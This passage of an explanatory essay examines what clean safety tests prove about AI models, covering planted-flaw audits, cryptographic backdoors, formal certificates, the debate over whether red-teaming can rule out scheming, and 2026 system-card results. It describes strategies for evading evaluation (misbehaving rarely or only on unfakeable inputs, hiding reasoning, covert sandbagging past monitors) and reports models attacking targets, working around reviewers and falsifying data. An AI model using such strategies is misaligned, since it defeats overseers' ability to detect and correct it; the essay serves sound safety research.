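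*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger collection, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. Because each behaviour appears in several models, catching all 56 would be weaker evidence than catching 59 unrelated flaws. The catch rate depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which is the main result for anyone who wants to use planted flaws to measure how well audits work. Auditors did better when the model had learned its behaviour from documents than when it had learned from demonstrations, and training the model not to disclose the behaviour made it even harder to find.

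If the catch rate for a planted behaviour depends on how it was planted, the rate for a natural flaw could easily be different again. Researchers usually plant a flaw through brief, narrow training at the end, which may make it easier to find than one that developed gradually. Many current models are also bad at concealing information, so a search that relies on the model revealing its flaw will do well on today's planted flaws and perhaps badly on a more capable model. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because a planted password is an arbitrary phrase, while many natural failures occur in response to whole families of inputs.

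Testing a search on natural failures would avoid some of these problems. A developer could take failures discovered after release and check whether its earlier search would have found them, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking. But known failures are a biased sample, because somebody has already found them.

### Triggers that no search will find

A search would have almost no chance of catching some flaws. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits. Changing one letter of the input changes the hash unpredictably, so a tester can't move towards the right input step by step. Someone who read the model's parameters might notice the condition and still be unable to write an input that meets it.

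Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such inputs could still turn up in a large deployment. With 80 zero bits, they would not turn up unless somebody made one on purpose. The table shows how long ChatGPT, at 2.5 billion messages a day, would take on average to receive one by chance.

| Leading zero bits | Chance per message | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 10 hours |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 14 months |
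| 80 | 1 in $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.3 trillion years |

The example works better with 30 or 40 bits. A test of a million prompts would almost certainly miss the flaw, but users would run into it. A tester who knew the condition could find a matching input quickly, since a modern graphics card can compute a trillion hashes in a few minutes without running the model. So the difficulty at 40 bits comes from not knowing what to look for. At 80 bits, an ordinary tester couldn't find a matching input even knowing the condition, although an attacker with computing power on the scale of the Bitcoin network could.

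Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of example into a proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest developer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If small details of the input encode a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

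A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Even seeing some of the developer's triggered inputs wouldn't help the tester make new ones. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of internet security relies on it. The proof also assumes that the tester can only run the model. Someone who could read the parameters might spot the part that checks signatures.

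The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the parameters and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, which start from random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The developer draws those numbers from an altered distribution, and telling it apart from the normal one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The proof does not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) does build a cryptographic check into a transformer. The check makes the backdoor infeasible to trigger without the key, which is a weaker property than being infeasible to notice.

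These results rule out a test that works for every possible model. They give little evidence of how common such backdoors are, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature check by accident. They matter most to someone who receives a model from a supplier they don't trust.

A model could evade a search without cryptography by behaving well whenever an input looks like a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 of the inputs it treats as real, and treats only 1 percent of test inputs as real. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but the model will misbehave about 10 times in the first 10,000 real requests. A large enough test would eventually reveal the flaw, unless the model can recognise every test input.

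*When can we trust model evaluations?* concludes that a behavioural test is trustworthy only if there is separate reason to believe the model isn't gaming it. Other behavioural tests can't supply that reason, because the model could game those too. One reason might be that the model is too weak to tell whether it is being tested. Another might be that the tests are nearly indistinguishable from real use, as Deployment Simulation tries to make them, though a model could still wait to misbehave until it sees something that no replayed conversation contains.

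### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that a defined set of inputs contains no failures, or that failures within it are rarer than a stated rate, whereas a failed search may show only that nobody found one. The proof does not cover inputs outside that set.

In exact verification, a tester states a set of inputs $X$ and a property $P$, and a program proves that

$$P(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

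or returns a counterexample. For networks built from simple on/off units, the program can divide the inputs into regions where every unit is either on or off. The network is linear inside each region, so the program can check it exactly. The difficulty is the number of regions, since 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found ways to avoid checking most of them and verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Language models are vastly larger and contain operations that are harder to handle.

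A certificate also requires a mathematical definition of the property being certified. Ziegler and colleagues say they couldn't use certificates in the injury project because they had deliberately chosen a failure with no formal definition. A program might have proved that the classifier's score stays below the threshold after certain word changes, but not that the text contains no injury.

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability at least $p > 1/2$, then no change to the picture smaller than

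$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. The tester estimates $p$ by sampling, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49 percent of ImageNet photographs. Each certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier's answer on one picture. It doesn't cover larger changes, even those a person would find just as harmless. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

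Words can't vary by small amounts, so a guarantee for text can instead limit how many tokens an attacker adds. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defense removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the request. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack can't succeed if the filter would have caught that request on its own.

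This covers every possible ending of up to $d$ tokens, including ones no search would find. It doesn't cover paraphrases, role-play or harmful requests that the filter misses even without an added ending. It also causes more false alarms. With $d = 20$ the filter runs 21 times on each request, and if each run independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 19 percent of harmless requests.

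A statistical certificate gives an upper bound on the failure rate over a declared distribution of prompts, rather than a guarantee about the worst case. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) takes this approach. A tester defines a distribution of prompts, samples from it at random and calculates a confidence interval. The arithmetic is the same as for any random sample, including the rule of three, but the certificate covers only the distribution sampled, so the test prompts can't come from the wrong source.

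Suppose a tester combines 10 roles, 1,000 tasks and 500 phrasings into 5 million prompts, and tests 3,000 of them at random without a failure. The tester can certify with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the prompts. Almost 5,000 prompts could still fail, and an attacker needs only one. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the tester could rule out failures by running all 5 million, provided the judge makes no mistakes. A partial sample can't rule them out, and as Wu and Hilton point out, a sample with no failures can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

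### The dispute over red-teaming and scheming

The value of a null result is most disputed for scheming, in which a model deliberately works against its developer's safety measures while appearing to comply. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* (Redwood Research, 2024) that searching for bad behaviour might well expose a schemer but can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't one.

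His argument starts with a developer who wants a test that blocks 95 percent of schemers and only 10 percent of honest models. If the model has a 20 percent chance of being a schemer before the test, the chance of releasing a schemer is 1 percent. A passing result has to be $0.90/0.05 = 18$ times as likely for an honest model as for a schemer, which he rounds to a Bayes factor of 20. He thinks red-teaming might provide a factor of 2 but doubts that it could reach 10. With a factor of 2, 45 percent of schemers would pass, and the chance of releasing one would be 9 percent. Even a technique that is right 90 percent of the time provides a factor of only 9.

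He describes two simple strategies that a capable schemer could use to pass. One is to misbehave only on inputs that nobody could have faked. For example, a model working inside an AI company could wait for a million-token context full of real experiments, software and research papers from after its release. The tester might be able to fake such a context, but only with enormous effort, and could not be sure of having removed every clue.

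A model's other strategy is to misbehave very rarely, which works even if it can't tell tests from real use. Shlegeris estimates that a developer could afford to test about 0.1 percent as many inputs as the model will see in deployment. If the model misbehaves at random on 7 inputs in a billion, it has a 99.3 percent chance of passing a test of a million inputs and a 99.9 percent chance of misbehaving at least once on a billion real ones. Passing the test has a Bayes factor of only about 1.007, so it barely lowers the probability that the model misbehaves at this rate.

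A model cannot rely on acting rarely to escape detection if it has few real opportunities to do damage. If it will get only 10 chances to do serious damage and wants a 50 percent chance of using at least one, it has to act on each with a probability of about 7 percent. A test with 10,000 convincing imitations of those chances would catch it hundreds of times. Shlegeris agrees but adds that a developer who knows where the few real chances are could probably do better by guarding them directly.

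An aggressive search will probably find something, because current models are easy to push into bad behaviour with unusual inputs whether or not they are scheming. The developer then has to decide whether the behaviour comes from a hidden plan or just confusion. Researchers can try to calibrate the search on models they have trained to scheme, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Training the model on red-team inputs makes a later null result even weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to recognise such inputs. Developers still have an incentive to do this training, since it makes the model more likely to pass.

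Davidson, discussing the same issue on the Alignment Forum, is more optimistic that scheming would produce evidence if it existed. If weak schemers play along to avoid detection, developers can use their work to build better tests for the next generation. A later model would then have to be much more capable than its predecessors to cause a catastrophe on its first attempt without being noticed. This is a good argument against assuming that schemers will stay hidden forever, but it depends on the weaker models working honestly on the tests. Shlegeris warns that a scheming model asked to write test inputs might deliberately put clues in them.

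Another reply is that developers don't need proof that a model will never misbehave. If red-teamers have a reasonable chance of producing an alarming demonstration from a dangerous model, that could be enough to stop its release. Shlegeris largely agrees that such demonstrations are valuable, but he expects the typical result to be more ambiguous and thinks a developer under commercial pressure could interpret it however it liked.

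Weak evidence from several tests can also be combined. Bayes factors of 2 from red-teaming, 3 from examining the model's internals and 3 from studying its training would multiply to 18, close to his target. But the factors can be multiplied only if the tests are independent, and a schemer that is good at passing one test may be good at passing the others.

Shlegeris doesn't recommend giving up red-teaming, but he suggests that a responsible developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other control measures, which limit the damage even if the model is a schemer. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which Shlegeris co-wrote, sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The developer could try to show that the model is unable to scheme, that it is unable to do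 serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it. Arguments from inability also rest on a kind of null result, since they assume that the model would have shown the ability if it had it.

### What developers concluded from clean tests in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports several tests in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol often misbehaved and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without the released product's safeguards.

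| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a block by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |

Sol's failures make Astra's zeros more informative because they show that the tests can produce the behaviour in a closely related model. OpenAI built the tests of the reviewer and the barriers after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned those particular tests. Together, these facts are fairly strong evidence that Astra breaks such rules less often than Sol in similar situations.

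A count of zero is weaker evidence about situations other than those tested, as OpenAI acknowledges. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its warnings that a zero doesn't establish reliability. The hacking test, for example, involved only two kinds of planted server and unusually difficult tasks. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than Sol but doesn't repeat the warning.

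UK AISI found failures that OpenAI's hacking test had not. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Later AISI figures reversed the order of the two models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent.

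AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it recognizes the simulation, the test overstates the danger. A model's awareness of being tested can therefore weaken the evidence from a positive result as well as from a null one.

Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much the model was allowed to reason. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

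OpenAI also ran, in effect, a planted-flaw test on its own monitors. It instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and found that Astra could do this without the monitors detecting it. Transformer reports that OpenAI concluded it would probably not catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. By Bayes' rule, detecting no sandbagging is then almost no evidence that none occurs. This gap in detection also weakens any argument that Astra is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks.

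OpenAI relied on the clean results more heavily in its release decision than these warnings would suggest. It writes that the alignment tests make it confident in releasing Astra despite the model's less revealing chain of thought, but some of those tests also rely on the chain of thought. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the related concern that if a model still reasons about how a test works but the reasoning doesn't appear in the text, a low measured rate of such reasoning is a sign of worse monitoring. OpenAI says that evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading deserve similar treatment to ones it saw in training.

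Anthropic's system cards also move from tests to an overall judgement. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties" and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, to which Anthropic had assigned a very low alignment risk. The reassurance therefore depends partly on how good the tests of Fable 5 were. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of an earlier card. It argues that the monitors can't detect reasoning that the model never writes down, and that most of the models used as judges came from the same family as Opus, so they may share its blind spots. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

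In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Bayes' rule supports raising the estimate, because failures that earlier assessments had not anticipated are evidence that those assessments had a lower catch rate than Anthropic had assumed.
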